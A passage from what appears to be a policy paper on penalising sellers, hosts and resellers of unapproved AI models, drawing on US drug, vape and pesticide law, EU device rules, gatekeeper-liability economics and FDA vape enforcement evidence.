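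Nobody had claimed that Dotterweich knew about the shipments. An appeals court overturned his conviction because it thought Congress had meant to punish only the company, but the Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had preferred to put the risk on people with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" before they joined in the trade, since the public could not protect itself. He admitted this could be harsh, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees had a responsible share in a sale. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress must be explicit if it wants to punish an officer who knew nothing.

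Frankfurter's reasoning fits the sale of unapproved products better than it fit the sale of the drugs in Dotterweich's case. Dotterweich could hardly have identified a substandard batch without testing it, but a wholesaler can look up whether the FDA has approved a drug. Resellers of AI models could check a model's approval the same way only if the regulator published its decisions.

A drug seller can protect itself with a guaranty, a signed statement from its supplier that the drug may lawfully enter interstate commerce. The guaranty must give the supplier's name and address, the supplier must reside in the US, and the seller must have received the drug in good faith. The seller then escapes the basic criminal penalties even if the drug turns out to be unapproved. Giving a false guaranty is an offence, except for a firm that relied on a similar guaranty from its own supplier. Wholesalers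 can therefore pass the assurance down a chain, and the firm that first signed it bears the blame if it is false. In *United States v. Walsh* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the ban on false guaranties, unlike the ban on shipments, does not specifically mention interstate commerce.

The guaranty does not protect against the higher penalties for repeat offences and fraud, and the government can still ask a court to stop the sales. In *Dotterweich* the Court also left open what happens when a firm holds a guaranty but makes its own claims on its own label. A reseller that renamed Alder and advertised it as safe for hospitals would raise the same question.

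Another clause protects a seller that received goods from another state and passed them on in good faith. The seller keeps this protection only if, when asked, it tells officials who supplied the goods and hands over the paperwork. The FDA can then pursue the supplier.

The rules on free drug samples instead reward active checking. A manufacturer or distributor can owe up to $1 million if its representatives are repeatedly convicted of selling samples. A conviction does not count if the firm proves that it diligently ran an independent audit system and still could not reasonably have caught the sale. This exception does not apply if the convicted representative was a supervisor.

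The ban on unapproved drugs applies less clearly to a local shop, because it covers moving drugs into interstate commerce. A separate ban covers firms that receive goods from another state and then deliver them, but only if the goods are adulterated or misbranded. Lack of approval alone does not make a drug either of these, so the FDA often argues that an unapproved drug is misbranded because its label lacks adequate directions for use.

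### Vaping products and the corner shop

Congress wrote a more direct rule for shops when it put tobacco products under the FDA in 2009. A new vaping product needs a marketing order, which its maker applies for. A product without a required order counts as adulterated under the U.S. Code, even if nothing is wrong with its contents. The Code bans receiving adulterated goods from another state and delivering or offering them to anyone. A shop that stocks an unauthorised vape from out of state therefore commits its own violation, even though it did not make, import or ship the product.

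The FDA can fine a shop that sells unauthorized vapes up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation, without showing that the shop knew they were unauthorized. In September 2023 it sought $19,192, then the inflation-adjusted maximum for a single violation, from each of 22 retailers for selling Elf Bar vapes.

The maximum penalty is much higher for intentional violations. A firm that intentionally sells a product without the required order risks $250,000 per violation. If it continues after a written notice, it can owe $250,000 for the first 30 days, and the amount doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million per period. The total for one proceeding cannot exceed $10 million, which a seller that kept violating would reach in the twelfth period.

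A guaranty would not protect a vape shop from these fines, because it removes only the basic criminal penalties. However, the FDA must consider the shop's culpability, past violations and ability to pay when setting a fine, so an honest mistake can reduce the amount without excusing the violation. This seems fair where sellers can easily check their products, as a vape shop can by comparing its stock with the FDA's published list of authorised products.

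The FDA can also bar an outlet from selling any tobacco products, but only for repeated breaches of other rules, such as the minimum age for buyers. Distributors that know of tobacco products in illicit trade must also tell the Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary.

### Pesticides

Pesticide law states the seller's offence most plainly. Title 7 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for "any person in any State to distribute or sell" a pesticide that is not registered with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The ban applies even if the pesticide never crosses a state line. It also covers pesticides whose registration has been cancelled or suspended, unless the EPA allows sales to continue.

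Some registered pesticides are for restricted use, which generally means only trained and certified people may apply them. A seller breaks the law if it supplies one outside those restrictions, so it has to know something about its customer. The same would be true of an AI model approved only for some customers.

The EPA can fine a wholesaler or retailer up to $5,000 per offence, before adjustment for inflation, without proving that it knew the pesticide was unregistered. The U.S. Code allows the agency to issue a warning instead if the seller took due care. Only a knowing violation can lead to prison, for up to a year. The maximum fine for a knowing violation is $50,000 for a firm that registers or produces pesticides and $25,000 for other sellers.

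A pesticide guaranty protects sellers from civil fines as well as criminal penalties, and it transfers the penalties to the supplier that signed it. But the seller must have bought the pesticide in the "same unbroken package", so a firm that repackaged pesticides the way Buffalo Pharmacal repackaged drugs would get no protection. A guaranty also would not excuse a seller that defied an EPA order.

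The EPA can send a stop-sale order to anyone who owns, controls or has custody of a pesticide, so it can order the warehouse holding the stock directly instead of relying on the manufacturer to pass the order on. A similar power for AI models would let a regulator send its order to every cloud company running a model. The Commerce Department ordered only Anthropic to act over Fable 5.

Carriers that only transport pesticides are exempt if they let officials copy their records. In AI, the closest equivalent would be a network operator that carries encrypted requests without knowing which model they are for.

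The law also generally requires a supplier to refund the purchase price if a suspension leaves a dealer with pesticide it can no longer use or resell, unless the supplier gave written notice at the time of sale that it would not.

### When is a marketplace a seller?

Both Amazon and eBay have carried listings for unregistered pesticides, but only Amazon paid the EPA. In 2018 it agreed to pay about $1.2 million to settle nearly 4,000 alleged violations, or roughly $300 each. Outside merchants had offered the pesticides, but Amazon had stored them in its warehouses and shipped them to buyers. Because Amazon settled, no court had to decide whether this made it a distributor. The EPA had a good argument that it did, because the legal definition of "distribute or sell" includes holding pesticides for sale, shipping them and delivering them. Congress moved those acts into the definition in 1988,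 having previously listed them in the offence itself.

The Justice Department sued eBay in September 2023, alleging that the company had sold or distributed at least 23,000 unregistered, misbranded or restricted-use pesticides. It also cited more than 343,000 listings for devices that defeat vehicle emissions controls and about 5,600 paint removers containing methylene chloride, a solvent that retailers may not distribute for that use. The EPA had sent eBay a stop-sale order for certain pesticides in June 2020. According to the complaint, eBay kept listing some of the named products, so the EPA named 20 of them again in a second order a year later.

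Judge Orelia Merchant of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York dismissed the case, *United States v. eBay Inc* (2024), in September 2024. Her ruling depended largely on the word "sell", which neither the pesticide law nor the Clean Air Act fully defines. She held that, in its ordinary meaning, a seller must possess the goods or hold title to them, and eBay did neither. It did not matter that eBay took the buyers' money, charged a fee and promoted listings. She also held that eBay had not caused the sales of emissions devices, because its tools did not induce merchants to sell those devices in particular.

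Merchant held that eBay could not have violated the stop-sale order either, because it had not sold the pesticides. She did not decide whether eBay had "distributed" them, because the government had argued only that it sold them or offered them for sale. Under her reasoning, Amazon's position would have been different because it had possession of the goods in its warehouses.

The government did better on the paint removers. The solvent rule also covers anyone who introduces the product into commerce. eBay argued that this meant only the first sale, but Judge Merchant disagreed, relying partly on a 1944 appeals court ruling about the same phrase in food and drug law. She found it plausible that eBay was a retailer under the rule.

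But the solvent claim then failed under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Merchant accepted eBay's argument that the government was really complaining about eBay's failure to remove other people's listings. In her view, neutral services such as automatic messages and payment software did not contribute to what made the listings unlawful. Reuters' *EBay wins dismissal of US lawsuit over sale of harmful products* (2024) attributed the dismissal of the whole case to Section 230, but Section 230 was decisive only for the paint removers, because the pesticide claims failed on other grounds.

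The government appealed the eBay ruling but then dropped the case, according to the law firm Sidley's newsletter *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025). In June 2025 the government was still appealing its loss in a similar case against EZ Lynk, whose devices could defeat a vehicle's emissions controls when paired with another company's software. The trial judge in that case had also applied Section 230, even though EZ Lynk sold its own hardware.

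Merchant's ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that "sell" would be a poor word to use in an AI law. A customer who uses Alder through an API gets neither title to the model nor possession of its weights. Under her definition, even Alder's developer does not sell it. A ban on offering access to an unapproved model would avoid this problem.

Section 230 could still block a government suit against a download hub, which, much like eBay, displays files that other people upload. A cloud company that runs Alder has a weaker claim to protection, because it produces the answers on its own machines. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, and Congress could exempt a new AI law from it, though a state legislature could not.

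### Medical devices and the duty to check

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation gives distributors a list of checks, much like the AI Act's list for high-risk systems, instead of relying on guaranties. Article 14 requires them to "act with due care". Before supplying a device, a distributor must verify that it has a CE marking, a declaration of conformity, a label and instructions, and an identification number where the rules require one. For a device from outside the EU, the distributor must also check that the importer has added its own details. Distributors may do most of these checks on a representative sample.

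If the distributor has "reason to believe" that a device breaks the rules, it must hold the device back and inform the manufacturer. It must also tell the authorities if the device is fake or presents a serious risk.

For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent assessor must be involved before the manufacturer can apply the CE marking. The distributor does not repeat that assessment. If it carried out its checks and had no other warning, it has met its duty even if the assessor made a mistake. A US drug wholesaler without a guaranty would not have that defense. An EU distributor that sells a device under its own name generally takes on the manufacturer's duties, unless the two have agreed that the label will identify the manufacturer. EU countries set their own penalties.

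The table compares a seller's position under the four regimes. The US amounts are those in the statutes, before adjustment for inflation.

| Regime | Trigger | Mental element | Required check | Defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Moving an unapproved drug into interstate commerce | None for the basic offence | None stated | Good faith with a signed guaranty from a US supplier | One year in prison and $1,000; three years and $10,000 for repeat offences or fraud |
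| US vaping products | Receiving and offering a product without a marketing order | None; intent raises the fine | None stated | None against civil fines, though low culpability can reduce them | $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding; $10 million if intentional and continued after notice |
| US pesticides | Distributing or selling an unregistered product | None for civil fines; knowledge for crimes | None stated | Guaranty for an unopened package; a warning is possible after due care | $5,000 per offence; for crimes, $25,000 and one year in prison |
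| EU medical devices | Supplying without the checks, or despite reason to suspect a breach | Lack of due care | Marking, declaration, label, instructions, importer's details and identification number | Having carried out the checks with due care | Set by each country |

The three US regimes let sellers choose how to check for approval but hold them responsible for the result. Sellers of drugs and pesticides often ask for a guaranty. The EU approach is more predictable for sellers, but a distributor can complete every required check and still supply a bad device.

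### Can the same rules cover a model that changes weekly?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation would suit frontier models. Under such regulation, a government licence depends at least partly on a minimum amount of testing. They identified four ways in which it fits poorly: the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, the risks can spread, and several firms share the work of building and supplying a model. They still thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable.

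*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation and urges governments to seriously consider it for frontier AI. But it also recommends groundwork for governments to do before they apply it to frontier models. The two works therefore disagree more about how soon a government should prepare for approval regulation than about whether it could ever work.

Of the four problems, defining the product would cause sellers the most trouble. A drug's formula may stay the same for years, whereas a developer can change a model's weights, hidden instructions or filters within a week without renaming it. Fable 5, for example, kept its name when it returned with a new filter. Pesticide law forbids the sale of a product whose composition differs from the registered one. If the same rule applied to models, a small update could put every seller in breach, including resellers that couldn't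 detect the change. But if updates never needed approval, a developer could get approval for a safer version and then supply a riskier one.

Since 2022, US medical-device law has let a manufacturer get approval for a plan of future changes and then make those changes without applying again. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. Most of them do one narrow job, such as flagging a particular problem on a scan, so it is much easier to say in advance which changes are acceptable than it would be for a general-purpose model. The developer of such a model would probably have to certify each new version, and sellers would rely on the certificate.

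Guaranties would need changes too. The pesticide guaranty covers a sealed package that was lawfully registered when the seller received it, but API access has no package and no single moment of delivery. FDA rules allow a continuing guaranty that covers future shipments, which is closer to what an API seller would need. The developer would also have to tell sellers promptly about any suspension, or sellers could keep relying on a guaranty that was no longer true.

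A US guaranty must be signed by someone in the United States. If Alder's developer were abroad and had only published the weights, an American host would have nobody to sign one and would bear the whole risk. That risk might lead hosts to deal only with developers that a US regulator could punish, but it would also discourage them from offering harmless foreign models whose developers didn't want to do the US paperwork.

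Uncertainty about harm is mainly a problem for the regulator. A pharmacy does not repeat a drug's clinical trials, and a cloud company would only have to check whether Alder had approval, not decide whether it was dangerous. But if the regulator's tests were poor, strict penalties would discourage sellers from offering models it had wrongly rejected.

The case for involving sellers is stronger when a product can harm people other than the buyer. Someone who takes an unapproved drug usually bears the risk, and so has a reason to avoid it. A customer who wants a model for cyberattacks doesn't bear the damage, so the seller may be the only party to the sale with a reason to refuse.

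US drug law can hold everyone with a responsible share in a shipment liable. The same rule for AI would cover a developer, a cloud company and a routing service that all took part in answering one request. It would also let the government fine all three firms for the same answer, so lawmakers would have to specify whether each request, each day or each model counted as a violation.

Approval law should work better for services than for goods in one respect. When the EPA stops further sales of a pesticide, buyers keep what they have bought, but a cloud company can cut off a model for all its customers at once, as AWS did with Fable 5. An inspector can also check remotely whether a public service is still available by sending it a request. This advantage is lost for open weights once people download them.

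## When should penalising a seller work in theory?

A shop that refuses to stock an unauthorised vape prevents a sale even if the FDA never finds the manufacturer. Governments use the same idea when they make accountants and lawyers liable for their clients' frauds. Kraakman (1986) named this strategy gatekeeper liability in *Gatekeepers*. Later writers on internet companies built on his analysis, and much of their work applies to sellers of AI models.

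### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability is likely to succeed only under four conditions. The penalties a government can realistically impose on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter it. The gatekeeper must lack a strong enough reason of its own to refuse. The gatekeeper must also be able and willing to stop the violation reliably, even if the wrongdoer tries to get around it. Finally, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect violations at a reasonable cost.

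The table applies these conditions to three sellers of an unapproved model, with the developer as the wrongdoer.

| Condition | Cloud distributor | Reseller | Host of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the developer fail | Seldom, if the developer is large and domestic | Depends on whose model it resells | Often, if the developer is foreign or anonymous |
| The seller has too little reason of its own to refuse | Partly true | Usually true | Often true |
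| The seller can reliably stop the violation | For its own copies, but not the developer's API or other clouds | For its own customers, unless they go to the supplier | For its own copy only |
| The cost is reasonable | Yes, if the regulator publishes its decisions | Yes, on the same condition | Doubtful for a host with thousands of altered models |

For a cloud distributor, the hardest condition to meet is usually that penalising the developer directly doesn't work. When Commerce wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, one letter to Anthropic stopped sales everywhere. It is hard to argue that a government must threaten Amazon to influence a developer that responds within hours.

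Cloud companies also have some reason to refuse an unapproved model even without the threat of a fine, since they want to keep their corporate and government customers. But they earn a commission on every sale. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) counts the financial dependence of banks, lawyers and accountants on the large companies they serve among the well-known flaws of gatekeeper liability. Another flaw is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. For example, a cloud company might collect a signed assurance from every developer and never check the regulator's list.

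Resellers usually have less reputation to protect, but they often also have less power to deny customers access. A customer whom a reseller turns away may open an account with the reseller's supplier. Penalising resellers therefore achieves most where they serve customers that the supplier refuses or cannot see.

A seller might try to avoid liability by arranging its business so that it could not block anything. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, thought courts should be sceptical of such arrangements, which they compared to taxi companies putting each cab in a separate corporation to limit what an accident victim can recover. On their reasoning, a cloud company could not excuse itself by promising developers never to find out which models it was running.

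### Can the developer pay?

Economists have mostly studied who should pay compensation for harm, not who should pay a fine when a product lacks approval. Their reasoning also applies to fines, because both kinds of payment are meant to change behaviour, and neither works on someone who will never pay.

Lichtman and Posner give the example of a shop whose delivery driver injures a pedestrian. If the victim can identify the driver and the driver can afford the damages, there is little need to make the shop liable as well. Suppose the cheapest way to prevent accidents is for the shop to inspect its vans each morning. A driver who had to pay the full cost of an accident would insist on inspections, or on higher wages if the shop refused. The shop would then have a reason to inspect the vans even though it was not liable.

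This works only if the driver and the shop can bargain cheaply. And if the driver is poor, the shop can leave the liability with him, so that together they expect to pay no more for accidents than he can afford.

A large developer that sells through a cloud company is like the rich driver. If the law fines only the developer, the developer can use its contract to make the cloud company withhold Alder until it is approved. An anonymous developer that published its weights will never pay a fine, so it has no reason to ask hosts to wait for approval. It may also have no contract with them beyond a standard licence.

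Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harm Caused by Consumers to Others*, reached a similar result for a manufacturer whose customer injures someone with its product. If customers can pay, they alone should be liable. If customers are all alike and have limited assets, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer pay whatever part of the damages the customer cannot. In the market for models, the developer is the wrongdoer, like the customer, and the seller is in the manufacturer's position. If a developer were fined $100 million and the government could collect only $30 million from it, its sellers would owe the other $70 million.

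Hay and Spier also found that their rule can distort product safety when customers differ in wealth. For AI, the rule might lead sellers to turn away start-ups, including ones that intended to get approval, because sellers would owe least when they dealt with the richest developers.

The rule also doesn't help if the seller can't pay. Lichtman and Posner assume that the indirectly liable party is within the law's reach and can pay, but admit that this may not hold when the harm is catastrophic. A two-person firm that resells API access might close rather than pay $70 million, and its owners could then open another firm.

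Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, studied platforms that can search for harmful firms and block them. In their model, a platform charges firms a price for each contact with a user. A firm's gain from a contact is

α − θw − p

where α is the benefit to the firm, θ is the chance that the contact causes harm, w is what the firm itself must pay if it does, and p is the platform's price. Some firms are safe and some are harmful, and the harmful ones have both a higher α and a higher θ.

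If firms pay in full for the harm they cause, the harmful ones stay away and making the platform liable adds nothing. If they pay little or nothing, making the platform liable may lead it to raise its price to cover its expected liability, or to spend more on finding and blocking harmful firms.

A higher price drives out the harmful firms only if they value access less than the safe firms do. When w is zero, the harmful firms value access more because they have the higher α, so a price rise would drive out the safe firms first. The platform then has to screen firms. Cloud companies would face the same problem with developers that skip approval, because these developers save the cost of applying and may be able to afford a higher commission than their law-abiding rivals. Charging everyone more would therefore be a poor substitute for refusing unapproved models.

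Hua and Spier found less need for liability when users choose each transaction, as on a shopping site. If users can observe how carefully the site screens its sellers, and bear all the harm themselves, liability is unnecessary and may make society worse off. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Spier (2023) added that competition between similar platforms can also make liability unnecessary if users care about safety and a higher price would deter the harmful firms. Neither result applies well to models that help with cyberattacks, because the victims are outsiders and some customers want the dangerous product.

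### Will sellers drop lawful models too?

Hua and Spier found that even when a platform should be liable, the best amount of liability may be less than the harm that firms do not pay for. The platform does not count everything that firms lose when it blocks them, so full liability can make it screen too much.

*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) gives an example of this problem. A website owner posts photographs worth 200 each to her. One in ten infringes copyright, and the penalty for each infringing photograph is 1,000, which equals the harm. Two screening tools each cost 20 per photograph. Tool A catches half of the infringing photographs. Tool B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones. The table shows the average result per photograph, first for an owner who hosts her own site and then for an outside host that earns a fixed fee and pays the penalties.

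| Screening | Net gain to an owner who hosts her own site | Cost to a host on a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Tool A | 120 | 70 |
| Tool B | 110 | 60 |

The owner would choose tool A, which is also best for society, but the host would choose tool B because it saves 10 in penalties and loses nothing when lawful photographs disappear.

If an owner and a host could bargain freely, they would agree on tool A, since the owner would gain 20 from the switch and the host would lose only 10. But the owner cannot easily observe how the host screens, or prove in court that the host broke a promise to screen less. Competition helps only a little, because customers pick a host mainly for price and quality.

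Sellers of AI models would face the same temptation when a model's status was unclear. If a host was unsure whether a fine-tuned Alder still counted as approved, removing it would cost the host only a small fee, but the model's users might lose a tool they depended on. The risk should be lower for a cloud distributor that earns a percentage of sales, since it loses that income on every model it drops.

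Lichtman and Posner thought Hamdani had misdescribed the problem, because almost every seller in a competitive market captures only part of what its product is worth to the buyer. They argued that too much blocking matters because an internet subscriber also benefits people who do not pay for the connection, such as friends and online shops. They recommended subsidising subscribers instead of lightening liability, and pointed out that restaurants also bring customers to neighbouring businesses, but nobody wants to exempt restaurants from the health code for that reason.

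Unpaid benefits to others are a common problem and a weak reason for immunity. Still, a legislature seems unlikely to pay hosts to keep offering models whose approval is in doubt. Hamdani's example also works without benefits to outsiders. It requires only that the host pays the penalty, the customer bears the loss from a wrong removal, and the two cannot fix this by contract.

Hamdani considered lower penalties for hosts that share their customers' revenue. He calculated that if the host received 10% of the photographs' value, a penalty of no more than 200 would remove its preference for tool B. But he compared only the two tools. At a penalty of 200, a host that did no screening would earn 20 and expect to pay 20, so it would break even, while using either tool would leave it with a loss of 11. A penalty low enough to prevent over-blocking could therefore also lead a seller to stop checking.

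Another of his remedies, which works like a safe harbour, suits approvals better. The law specifies what a gatekeeper must check. A bar, for example, must ask a customer for proof of age, and can owe a penalty for not asking even if the customer turns out to be an adult. A seller of models could likewise be required to check a public register. After checking, it would have no legal reason to drop a model listed as approved.

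A pure knowledge standard, which holds gatekeepers liable only for misconduct they know about, would also prevent most over-blocking, but Hamdani warned that it encourages them not to look for misconduct. He would use this standard only together with a rule on what they must monitor.

Hamdani did not worry about hosts over-blocking material they know to be illegal, because such material almost always does more harm than good. This is less certain for unapproved models, since a harmless one may lack approval only because its developer never applied. But if a seller correctly drops that model, the approval requirement itself causes the loss.

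### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A cloud distributor expects a margin of $20 million from Alder, which has no approval, and would pay a $50 million fine if the government penalised it. It drops Alder when

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > margin

Suppose a reseller would make a $20 million profit from an unapproved model and would be fined $50 million if penalised. At a 50% chance of a penalty, the expected cost is $25 million, so the reseller drops the model. At 30%, the expected cost is $15 million, so it keeps selling. The turning point is 40%. If the government could not raise the chance above 30%, it would need a fine of more than about $67 million to deter the reseller.

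Whether the developer then applies for approval is a separate decision. Suppose that Alder brings in $1,000 million, that 40% of this comes through sellers, and that all of them drop the model. This blocks $400 million of sales, but some of those customers will buy Alder another way. Leakage is the share of blocked sales that moves to channels the penalty does not reach, such as the developer's own API. The developer seeks approval when

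revenue × sellers' share × (1 − leakage) > cost of approval

If half of the blocked sales move, the developer loses $200 million and will accept an approval cost of $150 million. If 80% move, it loses only $80 million and goes without approval. The loss equals the approval cost when 62.5% of the blocked sales move.

| Chance of a penalty | Leakage | Seller's choice | Developer's loss | Does the developer seek approval? |
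|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Does not arise | Keeps Alder | None | No |
| 50% | 50% | Drops Alder | $200 million | Yes |
| 50% | 80% | Drops Alder | $80 million | No |

A large fine on sellers can therefore succeed in making them drop a model and still fail to make the developer apply.

The example leaves out direct penalties on the developer. At 80% leakage, the developer already stands to lose $80 million in sales, so an expected fine of just over $70 million would be enough to make it apply. If the expected fine were above $150 million, it would apply even if the government did not penalise sellers.

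It also leaves out reputation. If a penalty would cost the cloud distributor another $20 million in lost business, the distributor would drop Alder even at a 30% chance of being caught, because it would expect to lose $21 million by continuing to offer it.

A seller that owns part of the developer, as Amazon owns part of Anthropic, has more reason to keep selling the model. If dropping Alder also reduced the value of the distributor's shares in the developer by $10 million, a 50% chance of a $50 million fine would no longer be enough to make the distributor drop it.

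The regulator may also refuse approval. A developer that would spend $150 million on an application to save $200 million in sales needs at least a 75% chance of approval to break even. If a government's standards are strict, penalising sellers could keep risky models off their platforms without leading many developers to apply.

The example also treats all lost revenue as lost profit. The developer would save the cost of running the model for the customers it lost, so its loss would be smaller. The sellers also might not act together. When one cloud company drops Alder, its rivals gain customers and have less reason to drop it too, unless the fine rises with sales.

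### Large developers and anonymous ones

The case for penalising sellers is weaker when the developer is large, solvent and based in the government's own country. The government can fine such a developer directly, and can set the fine high enough that getting approval is cheaper. The developer can then use its contracts to stop sellers from offering the model before it is approved. Fining sellers as well would add little deterrence, but would require more investigations and make sellers more likely to drop lawful models.

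There is still a reason to bind sellers to suspension orders and penalise them for disobeying, because the developer may be unable to switch off a cloud company's copies itself. But this does not require the cloud company to share the blame for the developer's failure to apply for approval.

The position changes if Alder's developer is abroad and has no assets that the government can seize. The developer can then ignore a fine, and its domestic sellers may be the only firms the government can punish. Penalties on sellers should work best if the developer keeps its weights private and depends on those sellers to reach customers, because the sellers can block most sales and the developer has revenue to protect. If customers can easily switch to the developer's foreign API, leakage will be higher and the developer will have less reason to seek approval.

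An anonymous developer that has published its weights is the hardest to punish, but a penalty on hosts cannot give it much reason to apply for approval. The developer may earn nothing from the model, in which case its lost revenue in the formula above is zero whatever the hosts do. The penalty can make the model less convenient to use, especially for customers without the hardware to run it, but it will lead to an approval only if a host applies in the developer's place. A host with a margin of $20 million would not spend $150 million to do that.

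## Has penalising sellers changed what producers do?

Nobody seems to have tested whether fining the sellers of an AI model makes its developer apply for approval. A test would need a country that required approval and punished sellers, where researchers could compare developers that depend on cloud companies with developers that sell mostly through their own APIs, before and after the penalties began. The US has no such penalties, and the EU's AI Act has none for firms that only resell access to a model. China acts against unfiled services, but its regulator has not published the figures needed to separate the effect of enforcement from other causes.

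The closest evidence comes from cases involving vapes, TikTok, counterfeit goods and medicines sold online, and timber. If sellers dropped the product, its producer could seek approval (or do whatever else the government wanted) or find another way to reach customers. Sales at the penalised shops could fall in either case, so sales figures alone cannot show that penalties brought producers into an approval system.

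### Vapes: many shops and few fines

Although the FDA can fine shops for selling unauthorised vapes, these products still make up most of the US market. *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 69.4% of e-cigarette spending in convenience stores, supermarkets and similar outlets went to unauthorised products in the four weeks to December 28, 2025. The study compared scanner data with the FDA's database and counted 4,421 unauthorised products and 146 that matched an authorised one.

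The true share could be higher, because the data leave out vape shops and websites. It could also be lower, because makers may redesign the label of an authorised product without telling the public, which makes some legal products hard to recognise. Schoute and colleagues thought that the lack of public data on which products are legal also made it harder for retailers to comply.

Truth Initiative's earlier *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal products* gave a higher estimate, but the difference is poor evidence that enforcement worked. The two estimates used different data. Schoute and colleagues also counted near matches as authorised; had they not, their figure would have been 77.5%. The FDA also authorised JUUL's products in 2025, which made a well-known brand legal without any shop changing what it sold.

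Shops had little reason to fear a fine. By October 2024 the FDA had sought civil penalties from just over 150 retailers and 75 manufacturers (Shin, 2026, *The Impact of US Food and Drug Administration's Advisory and Enforcement Actions*). The agency relied much more on warning letters, and had sent over 1,000 to retailers by May 2026 (FDA, 2026). A shop that ignores a warning letter pays nothing unless the agency follows up. In 2023 the FDA sought fines of $19,192 from Elf Bar sellers. If a shop had a 1% chance of being fined that amount, its expected cost would be $192, which it could soon earn back by selling a popular brand.

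Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Wins Default Judgment Against NC Vape Distributor* (2026) describes a North Carolina firm, apparently Dream Distro, that the FDA accused of importing flavoured vapes from China. The firm never responded to the lawsuit, so the FDA won by default and could ask for a permanent ban on its sales of those products.

Customs seizures stopped goods before they reached shops, but they caught only a small part of the trade. The four seizures for which Shin gives values, made between December 2023 and September 2025, total about $139 million at retail prices. Reuters reported that one disposable vape, the Geek Bar Pulse, had estimated US retail sales of $582.8 million in 2024.

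### The fall of one brand

Shin, who works at the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products, studied what happened to Esco Bars, the second most popular e-cigarette brand among American school pupils who vaped in 2023. The maker had applied for authorisation, but in 2022 the FDA refused to accept the application because it lacked the information needed for a review. The maker kept selling. On May 12, 2023, the FDA issued an import alert, which allowed officials to detain shipments at the border. It then sent warning letters to the maker on May 25, retailers on June 22 and distributors on July 27.

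Shin estimated the effect by comparing weekly sales of Esco Bars with a weighted average of sales of ten other brands. The weights made the average follow sales of Esco Bars closely until the FDA acted, so the gap afterwards is the estimated effect. By the last week of 2023, sales of Esco Bars were 68.5% below the comparison. Over the last five months of the year, they were about 1.7 million units below it in total.

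Shin then repeated the calculation for 51 brands that the FDA had not targeted, to see how often a gap like this appears by chance. Two of them had a larger gap relative to how closely their own comparisons had matched them before May. Esco Bars therefore ranked third of 52, giving a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Two other ways of scaling the data gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.12. The result for the final week alone was stronger, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04.

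The fall in sales was probably real, but the study cannot show that pressure on shops caused it. Sales began to drop straight after the import alert, about five weeks before the FDA wrote to any retailer. The alert may have cut off shops' stock, which would reduce sales whether or not they feared a fine. The letters to retailers were also only warnings, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of actual penalties.

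The estimate may also be too high. Some customers probably switched to other brands, which would widen the gap if those brands were in the comparison. Sales that moved to vape shops or websites would also look like lost sales, because the data cover neither. But surveys found that the number of pupils using Esco Bars fell from about 440,000 in 2023 to 160,000 in 2024, which suggests that much of the decline was not just customers buying them elsewhere.

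The FDA could reduce sales of a brand it targeted, but customers could still buy similar products from other unauthorised brands. Reuters reported that Esco Bars and Elf Bars had both dropped out of the ten best-selling disposable devices in 2024, after the FDA blocked their imports, and that new brands had replaced them. Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, estimated that the US vape market grew by 30% that year, "driven entirely by illicit products". Altria competes with those products and has an interest in tougher enforcement, but the scanner data from 2025 also show a large illegal market.

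### Did vape makers seek approval?

Some e-cigarette producers have sought approval. By May 2026 the FDA had authorised 45 products, including ones from JUUL, NJOY, Vuse and Glas, according to Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*. Altria owns NJOY, and British American Tobacco owns Vuse. Both owners are large companies with American assets, and the FDA could pursue them directly, so their applications do not show that pressure on shops led producers to seek approval.

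Most makers of fruit and sweet flavours had little to gain by applying for FDA authorisation. As of December 2025, the FDA had authorised only tobacco and menthol flavoured products. Schoute and colleagues found that other flavours accounted for 38.8% of spending, none of it on authorised products. The maker of Esco Bars had already tried to get authorisation. If a maker can't get approval, losing some shops gives it a reason to launch a new brand or find new outlets, but not to apply.

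Makers also had reason to hope that the rules would loosen. In February 2025 the Attorney General told the federal bureau whose work includes policing tobacco sales to move resources to other priorities, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. In 2026 the FDA published new enforcement priorities for unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches. Doctors, parents and health groups sued in July, alleging that the new policy let products onto the market without the legally required review, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. The maker of Naked 100, a flavoured liquid, asked to join the case on the FDA's side, arguing that reversing the policy could push its products off the shelves, Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reported. A producer can evidently respond to a threat to its sellers by defending an exemption.

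In June the FDA (2026) proposed a rule to make it easier to identify illegal tobacco products from abroad and hold their manufacturers accountable. This suggests the agency does not think action against American sellers is enough.

### State registers

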